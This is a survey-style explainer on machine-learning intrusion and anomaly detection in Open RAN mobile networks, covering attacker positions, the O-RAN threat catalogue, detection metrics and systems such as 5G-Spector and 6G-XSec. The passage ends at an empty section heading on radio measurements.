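# Machine-learning intrusion and anomaly detection in Open RAN networks: methods and evidence of reliability

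## What is Open RAN, and where can it be attacked?

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that links phones to the operator's core network. Open RAN builds it from separable parts with open, standardised interfaces. Traditionally, an operator bought each base station as a single closed unit from one of a few vendors. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the specifications, describes these units as black boxes that operators could not tune closely to local traffic or easily combine with other vendors' equipment. Open RAN splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, which may come from different suppliers, and adds controllers that run third-party software. Most research uses O-RAN, the version that the O-RAN ALLIANCE specifies. This industry body formed in 2018 when two operator-led initiatives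 merged, and by October 2026 its technical documents ran to 162 titles, according to its *News & Events* page.

The interfaces that let an operator mix vendors also give attackers more places to enter. They continuously expose measurements that older base stations did not. Researchers train machine-learning models on these measurements to detect attacks, and many papers report accuracy near 99%. Judging such a figure requires knowing where the measurements come from and who could falsify them.

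### From a phone to an xApp and back

A phone moving away from the cell that serves it measures the signal strength of that cell and a neighbouring one, then transmits both figures in a report. The O-RU, the radio unit beside the antenna, converts the radio wave into digital samples and performs the first step of signal processing, a Fourier transform. It sends the result over a link called the open fronthaul to the O-DU, the distributed unit, which recovers the transmitted bits, allocates radio capacity among phones and reassembles packets. The O-DU forwards the report over the F1 interface to the O-CU, the central unit, which has one part for control signalling and another for user data.

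The O-CU also encrypts and decrypts traffic for the air interface, so user data pass through the O-DU in encrypted form. One O-CU serves several O-DUs, and each O-DU serves several O-RUs, so a fault or an attack near the top of this hierarchy can degrade a whole cluster of cells (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026, *C-RE-ACT*).

The O-CU sends the phone's two signal strengths over the E2 interface to the near-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). This controller hosts applications called xApps, which an operator can buy from third parties. An xApp that steers traffic calculates from the signal strengths that the neighbouring cell would serve the phone better, and sends a control command back over E2. The O-CU turns the command into a signalling message, which reaches the phone through the O-DU and the O-RU, and the phone changes cells. The near-real-time RIC runs control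 loops like this one in 10 milliseconds to 1 second. O-CUs and O-DUs that connect to it over E2 are called E2 nodes.

Much of the data E2 carries is less detailed than a single phone's report. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of O-RAN data, explains that E2 nodes mostly send key performance measurements (KPMs), such as throughput, packet delay and the share of radio resources in use. The node aggregates these over a period for one phone, one cell or one slice of the network. The raw radio samples usually stay at the base station, because sending them would saturate the links to the controllers and could reveal users' data. The survey also notes that some security applications need more than the aggregates contain, and a detector on the RIC can use only the data that reaches it.

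Signalling messages are a second source of data. A phone connects to the base station with Radio Resource Control (RRC) messages and registers with the core network with Non-Access Stratum (NAS) messages. The phone first sends a short preamble, and the O-DU answers with permission to transmit. The phone then requests a connection, and the O-CU sends the settings for it. The phone's next message is the first that can carry the NAS request that starts registration. This order matters for security because the base station uses resources on the phone before the core network has authenticated it.

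### The slower loop above

The near-real-time RIC contains a database, the shared data layer (SDL), with information on connected nodes and users. xApps read from and write to it, so one xApp's input may well be another's output. The RIC also has a messaging system and a mechanism for settling conflicts between xApps that try to control the same function. A single RIC usually controls several E2 nodes, and through them hundreds or thousands of phones.

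Above it sits Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the system from which an operator manages the whole network. The SMO contains the second controller, the non-real-time RIC, which works on time scales longer than one second and hosts applications called rApps. Two interfaces connect this upper level to the rest:

- O1 is the management interface. It carries configuration settings, fault alarms and performance counters, typically over longer periods than the KPMs on E2.
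- A1 runs from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC. It carries policies and supplementary information, and it supports the management of machine-learning models.

An A1 policy sets a goal, such as a latency target for a class of traffic, and leaves the xApps to choose the radio commands that meet it. The supplementary information is context that the radio network lacks. The standard defines only one type, a phone's location and velocity, but operators and vendors can add others. Because the SMO has data from the entire network, operators usually train machine-learning models there and deploy them to components lower in the network.

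Neither controller can make decisions within 10 milliseconds. Researchers have proposed handling such fast decisions with dApps, applications that run directly at the O-DU or O-CU and can use data too large or too private to send to a RIC. Mayhoub and colleagues still class dApps as an emerging extension in late 2026.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's position determines what the attacker can change and which data will show the change. Most detection research considers attackers in one of four positions.

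Anyone with a radio can attack over the air, using a modified phone, a jammer or a false base station that imitates the operator's own. The attacker needs no account on any O-RAN component, and can degrade radio conditions or flood the O-DU and O-CU with connection requests. A false base station can also collect subscriber identities and track their owners. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's list of threats, republished by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), includes a variant specific to the open architecture. Someone with physical access to an O-RU or its fronthaul link can use the operator's own radio unit as the front end of a false base station. Attacks over the air leave traces in RRC and NAS messages and in radio measurements.

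To attack the link between two components, a person needs access to the cables, switches or shared transport network. Salvat Lozano and colleagues describe an adversary who can drop or delay traffic on A1, E2 and F1 but cannot decrypt it and does not control the RIC. The attacks they consider range from 12% packet loss or 10 milliseconds of added delay to complete failure of the link. Milder attacks on the control interfaces can be hard to notice because the transport protocols resend lost packets, which hides the early signs. The fronthaul is more exposed. Where its control messages lack authentication, forged ones can temporarily stop an O-RU from serving phones, and interference with its clock signals can bring down a cell and disturb neighbouring ones, according to ETSI.

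A compromised E2 node is harder to defend against because it holds valid credentials. An O-DU may run software from a careless or hostile supplier, or an intruder may have taken over a working unit. The node can drop, delay or reorder the traffic passing through it without reading the contents. It also computes the KPMs it reports, so it can send false figures to the RIC over a correctly encrypted connection, and every xApp that relies on them then uses false data about that cell. A compromised O-CU is worse than a compromised O-DU in one respect, because it handles user data outside the air interface's encryption.

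Malicious or hijacked xApps and rApps have the most direct access to the network's controls. An xApp can influence a cell, a group of phones or a single phone. According to ETSI, a malicious one could track a subscriber, change a subscriber's priority, or issue commands that conflict with the base station's own decisions until service fails. If the RIC's access controls are weak, it can also read or alter data that other xApps have stored in the SDL. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Chiejina and colleagues in which malicious xApps degraded network performance by corrupting stored radio data and KPMs. A hostile rApp acts more slowly but over a wider area. An attacker who controls the non-real-time RIC can issue false A1 policies, which legitimate xApps would then carry out.

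Attackers can combine these positions. Equipment from two vendors may not be equally secure, and the O-DU relays management traffic between the O-RU and the systems above it. A weakness in the O-RU can therefore give an attacker a route into the O-DU and those systems.

### The threat catalogue

WG11, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security working group, wrote the list that ETSI republished. Each entry has an identifier, a title and a description. A matrix links each entry to the kinds of attacker involved, the weaknesses they would exploit and the components affected, and a separate assessment rates severity and likelihood. The assets to be protected include training data and trained models, so a machine-learning detector could itself be a target. The entries come from analysis of the architecture, so their number does not measure how often attacks happen.

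ETSI's June 2025 edition is version 3, but WG11 had reached version 8 by February 2026 and version 9 by July. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) reports that version 9 adds threats to the management of security configurations, threats to a recently specified interface named D2, and more threats to clock synchronisation. Version 9 also changes the rating method, so that ratings now reflect the risk that remains after the alliance's own security requirements are applied. Another 66 documents followed in October 2026, and any count of threats needs to state which version it comes from.

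Salvat Lozano and colleagues write that 60% of the risks in the catalogue (34 of 56) involve denial of service or degraded performance. An earlier paper, *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, gives the same share "as of 2024". The total of 56 must come from either an old version or a coarser way of counting, because Villa and colleagues, working from version 5, link 77 threats to the near-real-time RIC alone. The share in version 9 could therefore differ.

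Even as a rough proportion, it points to a difficulty for detection, because congestion, wrong settings and faulty software updates also cause packet loss, delay and dropped connections. Salvat Lozano and colleagues assume an attacker who exploits this by keeping the damage within the ordinary range, so that staff send the incident to maintenance instead of the security team. Their system locates the source of a degradation and recommends further checks, but does not try to distinguish attacks from accidents using the metrics alone.

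Researchers have run few experiments on some components that the catalogue links to many threats. Villa and colleagues compared version 5 of the catalogue with 35 papers and found more than 20 experimental studies of the near-real-time RIC, but none of the SMO or of O-Cloud, the computing platform on which the other components run. The catalogue links 48 threats to the SMO and 72 to O-Cloud. They attribute the imbalance mainly to access, because open-source versions of the near-real-time RIC are easy to obtain and run in a laboratory, whereas a realistic SMO is not. Most of the evidence on detectors also comes from the near-real-time RIC.

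### Why encryption leaves work for detection

The protection specified for the interfaces is strong. The table shows the measures that the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) listed in its February security update alongside the threats that Villa and colleagues counted for each interface in version 5. TLS is the protocol that secures web traffic, and IPsec and MACsec provide similar protection at lower network layers.

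| Interface | Specified encryption | Threats in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | TLS | 8 |
| O1 | TLS | 3 |
| E2 | IPsec | 2 |
| Open fronthaul, management traffic | TLS or SSH | 22 (whole fronthaul) |
| Open fronthaul, control and clock traffic | MACsec, optional | as above |
| Open fronthaul, user data | air-interface encryption; MACsec, optional | as above |

F1 is missing from the alliance's list because it belongs to 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks generally. Version 5 has no threat entry for it either, although attackers on F1 could degrade many cells at once.

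Open RAN software does not always follow the security specifications. Villa and colleagues report that Thimmaraju and colleagues built a tool to test A1 and found that policy servers often did not support TLS or OAuth, the standard means of checking what a client may do. The servers came from open-source projects, including the O-RAN Software Community, which publishes reference implementations. Commercial products may do better, but researchers build their testbeds largely from this open-source code. Protection also adds overhead. IPsec adds 57 bytes to every packet on E2 and some delay, and the fronthaul's tight timing limits leave even less room for it. Products may come closer to the specifications now that the alliance has a security certificate for O-RUs, introduced in July 2026.

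Even complete encryption would not stop every attack. An attacker can jam signals or delay packets without reading or forging a message. Flawed software can also be vulnerable to malformed messages from components it is meant to communicate with, even over a secure connection. Of the 21 weakness labels that Villa and colleagues collected from known vulnerabilities in O-RAN software, 11 concern memory-handling errors, which are the kind such messages can trigger.

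The most basic limit of authentication is that it establishes only which component is communicating, so a compromised O-DU or a malicious xApp with valid credentials passes the check. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has adopted the principle that people and software inside the network's perimeter "cannot be assumed to be trusted". Its requirements therefore include monitoring as well as encryption. Components must raise alarms for abnormal use of resources and keep counters that can reveal attacks on authentication and floods of traffic.

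### The vocabulary of detection

Intrusion detection is the automatic search for signs of attack in a system's data. One method is anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour and so can detect attacks nobody has seen before. Faults and harmless surges in traffic, such as from a football crowd, can also cause anomalies.

A true positive is an attack that the detector flags, and a false positive is a normal case that it flags by mistake. Suppose a test contains 1,000 cases, 100 of them attacks, and the detector flags 120 cases, of which 90 are attacks. The usual measures then come out as follows:

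- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags: 30 of 900, or 3.3%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.82. It has nothing to do with the F1 interface.
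- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly: 90 attacks and 870 normal cases out of 1,000, or 96%.

A detector that never raised an alarm would score 90% accuracy on this test, because nine cases in ten are normal. It also matters whether a "case" is a single message, a window of a few seconds or an entire recording, because a false-positive rate of 3.3% per message means far more alarms in a day than the same rate per recording.

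Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it becomes an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than any operator could handle.

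## How does a learned detector tell an attack from normal traffic?

A learned detector compares new network records with patterns from its training data. Detectors differ mainly in what those data contain. Some are trained on labelled recordings of attacks, and others only on normal traffic. This difference affects which attacks a detector can find and what its alarms mean.

### From records to an alarm

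*Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (Fard, Komarov and Wunder, 2026) follows a typical sequence of steps. Its radio records come from the O-DU once per second and summarise signal strength and quality, error rates, transmission power and bytes sent across all active phones. Because byte counters only increase, the first step is to convert them into bytes per second.

They then cut each recording into overlapping windows of 5 or 10 seconds, starting a new one every 2 seconds. For each window they calculated the mean and standard deviation of every measurement. This gave 44 numbers per window, called features, some of which record how much of the window's data was missing. Every window has the same number of features, as most models require, but averaging hides detail because a one-second burst makes up only a tenth of a 10-second mean.

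A trained model turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. Fard and colleagues set a threshold so that 1% of the normal windows in the training data scored above it, then applied it unchanged to new recordings. They counted an attack as detected if at least one window in its recording scored above the threshold.

Signalling messages need a different kind of window. *6G-XSec* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) creates one record for each RRC or NAS message, containing the message type, the phone's temporary and permanent identifiers, and its encryption settings. A window holds a fixed number N of consecutive records and moves forward one record at a time, so M messages yield M − N + 1 windows. Because message types are words, *6G-XSec* gives each type its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others.

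Testing a detector also requires a rule for labelling windows that contain both normal and malicious records. Fard and colleagues labelled a window an attack if at least half of its traffic flows were malicious, while Wen and colleagues required only one malicious message. A window in which one record in five is malicious would be normal under the first rule and an attack under the second, so the same detector output could receive different scores.

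Operators can train the model centrally in the SMO or use federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

A supervised classifier learns from labeled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the uplink error rate exceeds a certain value. A random forest trains many trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. If the labels distinguish several kinds of attack, the classifier can also identify the kind.

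Labelled attack data is hard to obtain. Wen and colleagues found that the few public datasets came from older LTE networks or left out control messages, and that recordings of attacks were especially scarce. Researchers therefore usually carry out the attacks themselves on a testbed and label the resulting data.

A supervised classifier has no category for an attack it was not trained on, so it can flag a new attack only if the features resemble those of a known one. A model trained on one kind of flood may well recognise another, because both fill the uplink. It would probably miss an attack that reveals a subscriber's identity with a single message.

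### Autoencoders trained on normal traffic

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer is narrower than the input, so the network cannot just copy the numbers and has to use regularities in the training data, such as the tendency of uplink and downlink traffic to rise together. If all the training data are normal, the network reproduces normal windows well but does poorly on windows that break these regularities.

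The reconstruction error measures how badly. For a window with features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and reconstruction x̂, it is the squared distance between the two:

RE(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

In this invented example, a detector uses three KPIs, each scaled from 0 to 1: uplink traffic, downlink traffic and uplink retransmissions.

| Window | Uplink | Downlink | Retransmissions | Reconstruction | Error |
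|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.32, 0.47, 0.11) | 0.0014 |
| Flood | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.3450 |

For the normal window, the error is 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0014. For the flood window, it is 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.345. To set a threshold, the operator runs the autoencoder on 1,000 further windows of normal traffic and sorts their errors from smallest to largest. Suppose the 990th error is 0.020 and the last ten are larger. If the operator sets the threshold at this 99th percentile, the detector raises an alarm for the flood window but not for the normal one. It would also raise an alarm for ten of the 1,000 normal windows, and at one window every 2 seconds, even a 1% rate produces many false alarms a day.

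The autoencoder needs no labelled attacks for training, but someone must check that the normal data contain no attacks. It can flag an attack nobody has recorded if the attack changes the measured features in an unusual way, but it cannot name the attack. Wen and colleagues trained an autoencoder on normal signalling alone, and it flagged every malicious sequence from five kinds of attack.

Wen and colleagues' experiment also shows how a percentile threshold can produce more false alarms than expected. They set it at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training data, so they expected to flag about 1% of normal sequences. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, the autoencoder flagged about 7%. They attribute the false alarms mainly to unusual message sequences and to interference, which causes phones to resend messages. Their dataset was also small,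 with little more than 100 connections. A model usually reproduces its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training errors tends to be too low. Fard and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each training window with a model trained on other recordings.

Other researchers choose the threshold differently. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained only on normal data from an O-RAN simulation, but its threshold is chosen to maximise the F1 score, which requires labelled attacks to calculate. *Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) describes a detector for faults in a mobile operator's network. The researchers consulted the operator's operations team when choosing the settings, and the detector flagged 0.243% of the data points that had passed two earlier filters. An operations team can judge how many alarms it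 has time to investigate, which a percentile does not take into account.

### Models that use the order of records

The order of messages can reveal an attack even when each message is legitimate. In normal traffic, a phone answers an authentication request with an authentication response. In one attack that Wen and colleagues studied, the phone answers with its identity instead, a message that also occurs in normal traffic but not at that point in the exchange.

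Sequence models take the order of records into account. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes records one at a time and carries forward an internal state that summarises the earlier ones. A Transformer processes the whole sequence at once and learns how strongly each record should influence the interpretation of the others. Fard and colleagues gave their sequence models the eight most recent overlapping windows, which together cover 24 seconds if each window lasts 10 seconds.

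The labels a sequence model needs depend on how researchers train it. Wen and colleagues trained an LSTM on normal traffic to predict the next record, and treated a large prediction error as an anomaly. This method needs no labelled attacks and can flag new ones, but with the same 99th-percentile rule it wrongly flagged about 9% of normal sequences. In *Advancing O-RAN Security*, Kouchaki, Moore and colleagues combined an LSTM autoencoder with a Transformer's attention mechanism in an xApp. They write that it identifies known and unknown intrusions, but their short demonstration paper gives no detection rates.

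In *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs*, Chatzimiltis, Shojafar and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to detect distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which several devices flood a network at once. Despite the word "anomaly" in the title, the LSTM is a supervised classifier. The data come from a 5G testbed with three cells and nine phones, up to five of them malicious. Each phone's KPMs were recorded every five seconds, producing 686,009 reports, of which 11,456 (1.7%) came from five kinds of flood. The LSTM classifies a phone's behaviour from 14 measurements in three consecutive reports.

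The attacks are clearly visible in these measurements. During attacks, average downlink throughput fell from 1.16 to 0.05 megabits per second, and uplink retransmissions nearly doubled. Uplink throughput, perhaps the most obvious measurement to check for a flood, rose by only 18%.

Chatzimiltis and colleagues trained a detector on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They report an F1 score of 0.98, a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 6.31%. The F1 score is presumably an average over attacks and normal traffic, because a detector that misses 6.31% of attacks cannot score above 0.97 on attacks alone, even with no false alarms.

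Christopoulou and colleagues had earlier got better results on the same testbed data with a simpler method. They classified each report by comparing it with the ten most similar reports in the training data, ignoring the order of the reports, and obtained a false-positive rate of 0.02% and a miss rate of 0.15%. Chatzimiltis and colleagues object that this method is slow in use because it makes so many comparisons, while their LSTM takes 0.03 milliseconds per sample. Speed matters on a RIC, but the results give no evidence that order helps to detect these floods. Order may matter more for attacks that build up gradually, which the researchers leave for future work.

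They also found that updating the LSTM with only new data reduced its F1 score on earlier days, to between 0.64 and 0.70 on three of them and to 0.36 on the fourth. Mixing in older data at a ratio of 0.3 kept the score at 0.96 or above on all four days.

### An anomaly is not yet an attack

Faults, congestion and wrong settings also cause anomalies, and ordinary use can too. In the invented example, a phone uploading a video from the edge of a cell might have KPIs of (0.70, 0.20, 0.45) and a reconstruction of (0.55, 0.30, 0.25). The error is 0.0725, more than three times the threshold, even though the traffic is normal.

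Some research on O-RAN anomaly detection looks at poor performance rather than attacks. Azkaei, Joshi and Exarchakos (2025), in *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics*, defined an anomaly as a phone's throughput falling well below its target. They considered two causes, competition for radio capacity and poor coverage. They trained four models on signal measurements and the share of radio capacity in use, taken from a public O-RAN Software Community file of 10,000 reports from 20 users.

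A random forest trained on the labels worked best. It found 86% of the anomalous reports, and 86% of its alarms were correct. An autoencoder found 73%, with 78% of its alarms correct. An isolation forest, which flags reports that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, found only 51%, but 95% of its alarms were correct. Azkaei and colleagues chose every model's settings by F1 score, so even the two models that learn without labels needed labelled data for tuning.

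These results are respectable for finding phones with poor service, but they provide no evidence about detecting attacks, because the file's labels do not mark any. A flood would also use up radio capacity and reduce other phones' throughput, so the same models might flag its victims without identifying the phone responsible.

An anomaly need not be rare either. In a second test, Azkaei and colleagues looked for neighbouring cells whose radio coverage was too poor for a phone to switch to them, and their model classed 41% of the reports on neighbouring cells as anomalous. This is useful for choosing a cell because it narrows the options, but a security team could not act on alarms at that rate.

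The distinction matters because the right response depends on the cause. Azkaei and colleagues propose moving an affected phone to a better cell. This helps a phone with poor coverage but would only move a flooding phone's traffic elsewhere. In Kouchaki and colleagues' system, a second xApp moves a suspicious phone into an isolated network slice with few or no resources. This contains a jammer, but a harmless phone at the edge of a cell would lose its already limited service.

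Wen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty even for signalling messages, which are more specific than KPIs. A phone may transmit its identity unencrypted because it is under attack, or because the network asked for the identity for a legitimate but unusual reason. They noticed that repeated attacks of the same type produced similar patterns of reconstruction errors, and they suggest training a supervised classifier on these patterns to sort the anomalies by type. This would again require labelled attacks, but only to train the classifier.

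### Explaining an alarm

Someone choosing between a repair and a security response needs to know which measurements caused the alarm. With an autoencoder, they can start by comparing how much each measurement contributes to the reconstruction error. In the invented flood window, retransmissions contribute 0.160 of the total error of 0.345 (46%), uplink traffic 36% and downlink traffic 18%.

More general methods work with any model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. For each feature, it compares the model's output with and without that feature, for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. A set of n features has 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 4 trillion for the 42 inputs in the DDoS detector (14 measurements at three times), so practical versions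 use a sample. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAInomaly*, tried to make SHAP fast enough for a RIC. Their detector is an autoencoder trained with a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the input. It can learn from a few labelled examples alongside many unlabelled ones. They tested it on the same O-RAN Software Community file that Azkaei and colleagues used, in which about 25% of the samples are labelled "anomaly".

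The detector's recall, averaged over normal and anomalous samples, was 80.17% with 100 labelled samples and 91.17% with all the labels. A plain autoencoder scored 43.46% and 65.13% respectively. Random guessing would score 50%, so the autoencoder's 43.46% is a weak baseline.

Basaran and Dressler explained the alarms by training a second neural network to estimate the Shapley values directly. Their method took 22 seconds in their benchmark, compared with 320 seconds for kernelSHAP, a standard sampling method. The same method took 34 seconds with their previous, larger autoencoder, so part of the gain came from the smaller one.

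The features that most influenced the model were the strength and quality of the signal from the phone's own cell, and the signal's ratio to interference and noise. Low values made the model more likely to raise an alarm. Basaran and Dressler interpret them as a sign of interference and gaps in coverage, which is plausible given the data. Low values would not help to identify an attack, because a jammer and ordinary interference both lower signal quality.

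SHAP explanations can also vary between similar alarms. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method that finds a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision. The comparison used three datasets of attacks on 5G networks, none of them specific to O-RAN. SHAP values fluctuated considerably between alarms for the same type of attack, while VoTE-XAI's explanations were much more consistent. They were also shorter, with 6 to 15 features on one dataset compared with 20 to 25 for SHAP.

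The two methods often differed on which features were important. Several features that appeared in more than 80% of the logic-based explanations received SHAP values at or near zero, although VoTE-XAI's explanations included all of SHAP's top features. An analyst who relied on SHAP alone could overlook measurements that the model's decision depended on. Even a logically correct explanation describes only the model, so it will reflect any quirk of the testbed that the model has learned.

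Chatzimiltis and colleagues added a language model to turn such numbers into text. Their LSTM runs in an xApp, but a large language model is too slow for the near-real-time RIC, so the xApp passes each prediction to an rApp. The rApp calculates LIME and SHAP values and puts them in a prompt with the measurements and their typical values in normal traffic and attacks. The language model then writes a summary, estimates how likely the alarm is to be wrong, and suggests responses such as limiting the phone's uplink rate. Other researchers have used language models as the detector. *DAST* (2026), for example, uses this approach to look for anomalies across several O-RAN interfaces.

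Wen and colleagues had earlier asked five chat models to analyse signalling sequences, and checked the answers by hand. The best model, GPT-4o, correctly identified four of the five attacks, and all five models recognised two normal sequences. With so few cases, the test demonstrates the approach more than it measures accuracy, and newer models may do better.

Neither Basaran and Dressler nor Chatzimiltis and colleagues tested whether their explanations help an operator. Basaran and Dressler measured how accuracy changed when they removed or restored their method's highest-ranked features, which checks only whether the ranking fits the model. Chatzimiltis and colleagues scored their explanations with readability formulas based on word and sentence length. On one scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, the results ranged from 6.65 to 60.39 depending on the language model and the prompt.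 Such formulas cannot detect false statements. One of the sample explanations in the researchers' prompt wrongly describes a retransmission value of 0.34 as matching the attack average, which the same prompt gives as 0.16.

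## How are attacks that arrive over the air detected?

Attacks over the air can leave traces in signalling messages and in radio measurements. A phone that abuses the connection procedure usually affects both. A jammer sends no signalling messages, so a detector has to rely on the jammer's effect on radio measurements. A false base station exchanges messages with phones, and the operator's equipment never receives them, so the operator can detect it only from what phones report about their surroundings.

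### Turning signalling into a security record

The KPMs that E2 normally carries, such as packet delay, are too coarse to show a single forged message. *5G-SPECTOR* (Wen, Porras and colleagues) therefore introduces MobiFlow, a format for security records modelled on NetFlow, which operators use to log internet traffic.

At the base station, a software agent copies the RRC messages that pass over the F1 interface between the O-DU and the O-CU. Some of these carry NAS messages, and the agent extracts the ones it can decrypt. It reduces each message to a short numerical code for its type. At a fixed interval, for example every 100 milliseconds, it sends the codes over E2 for every phone whose state has changed.

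On the near-real-time RIC, another agent expands each batch into one record per message. The codes alone do not show whether a phone has registered or completed its security setup, so the agent works this out by following the sequence of states in the 3GPP specifications. It also adds each connection's start and end times. Wen and colleagues placed this step on the RIC to avoid adding to the base station's workload.

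The finished record contains the phone's temporary and permanent identifiers, its latest RRC and NAS messages, its connection and security states, and the encryption and integrity algorithms in use. A separate type of record counts the connected and idle phones at a base station. Each record is 406 bytes. A phone normally exchanges fewer than 20 control messages when it attaches, so one attachment produces about 8 kilobytes at most.

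MobiFlow is an addition to the O-RAN specifications, and an operator would have to install the agent on its O-CUs and O-DUs. The design assumes that every node reporting to the RIC is trustworthy, so a compromised O-DU could falsify the records. The records are also sensitive because they can contain permanent subscriber identities. The later system 6G-XSec stores them in the SDL, which other xApps can access.

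### Rules for known attacks

5G-Spector, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2024, uses an xApp named MobiExpert to apply 33 hand-written rules to MobiFlow records. Some rules count events, such as connections to one cell that end within seconds, and raise an alarm when the number passes an adjustable limit. Others check the order of messages and flag a phone that reports its identity when the network has not asked for it. A third group checks for states such as a connection that is still unencrypted after its security setup.

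The rules cover seven published attacks. These can exhaust a base station's capacity for connections, disconnect a chosen phone, deny service by altering messages to or from the phone, extract a subscriber's identity in either direction, or disable encryption. The attacker needs a programmable radio and either a valid SIM card or a position between the phone and the base station.

In emulation, 5G-Spector detected all seven attacks and 11 variants of them, in 20 trials each. Wen and colleagues call the variants unknown attacks, but they wrote 90 more lines of rules before this test. The test therefore shows that an expert can extend the system quickly, but it gives no evidence that the rules would flag an attack nobody has described.

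To look for false alarms, Wen and colleagues replayed 31 recordings from LTE phones, 22 of normal traffic and nine of network failures. 5G-Spector reported no attacks and issued eight warnings, all for connections that did lack encryption or integrity protection. Four of the warnings came from the roughly 1,450 connections in the normal recordings. This is a good result on real traffic, but two of the rules had little opportunity to raise a false alarm, because each recording was made on a phone and shows only that phone's traffic. The rule for detecting attacks that disconnect a chosen phone looks for two active connections with the same temporary identity, and the rule for detecting attacks that exhaust a base station counts connections from many devices. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that two connections can also share an identity legitimately.

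They also carried out two of the attacks over the air in their laboratory. The victim's video call froze, and 5G-Spector raised the correct alarms. All the tests were small because their emulator could handle at most three phones. The average delay before a message reached the xApp rose from 140 milliseconds with one phone to 280 with three, and they could not test the system in a network with hundreds of thousands of devices. The *5G-Spector* code repository records that the software passed the symposium's evaluation, including its test of whether reviewers could reproduce the findings.

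### Learning the normal order of messages

In November 2024 largely the same team presented 6G-XSec at the HotNets workshop. It keeps the MobiFlow records but replaces the rules with MobiWatch, an xApp containing the autoencoder and LSTM described in the previous section.

Wen and colleagues recorded normal traffic from four models of commercial phone and from software phones on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. They ran the five attacks, all similar to ones that 5G-Spector covers, on the emulator. On these attack recordings, 89% of the LSTM's alarms were correct, and the autoencoder raised no false alarms. The autoencoder did raise false alarms on the recordings of normal traffic, which included real phones. One possible reason is that emulated phones behave more uniformly than real ones, which would make the attack recordings an easier test.

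| | 5G-Spector | MobiWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 33 hand-written rules | Autoencoder or LSTM trained on normal traffic |
| Attacks tested | 7, plus 11 variants | 5 |
| Attacks detected | All, after new rules for the variants | All, with none in the training data |
| False alarms | No attack alarms and 8 warnings in 31 recordings | About 7% (autoencoder) or 9% (LSTM) of normal sequences |
| Normal traffic | Recordings from LTE phones | Testbed traffic, little more than 100 connections |

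The two systems' false-alarm figures are consistent with their designs, because a rule flags only the patterns its author had in mind, not everything unusual. However, the figures come from different traffic and count different things, so they do not show that rules are more precise.

An operator can see from a rule's name what was detected, but not from an anomaly score. 6G-XSec therefore passes each flagged sequence to a language model, which has to classify the anomaly, explain it, identify the device responsible and suggest a response. MobiWatch filters the signalling first because running a language model on all of it would take too many resources. This arrangement is weak against an attack that extracts a subscriber's identity from messages to the base station. The resulting exchange complies with the standard, and four of the five language models that Wen and colleagues tried failed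 to recognise the attack. MobiWatch had flagged it, so those four models would have dismissed a correct alarm. Wen and colleagues recommend human review when MobiWatch and the language model disagree.

Neither system can detect a false base station, because the messages never reach the O-CU. An attack that stops the network's messages from reaching a phone is also hard for MobiWatch to detect, since the base station still records them as sent. Learned detectors can also fail when an attacker alters their input, a problem that *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) tries to solve with language models.

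Later researchers have tried to avoid both hand-written rules and training. *From Description to Detection* (2025) uses a language model to detect attempts to disconnect a chosen phone. It criticizes the earlier systems for needing either an expert to define rules and software to track every phone's state, or a substantial dataset to train a model.

### How attacks change radio measurements

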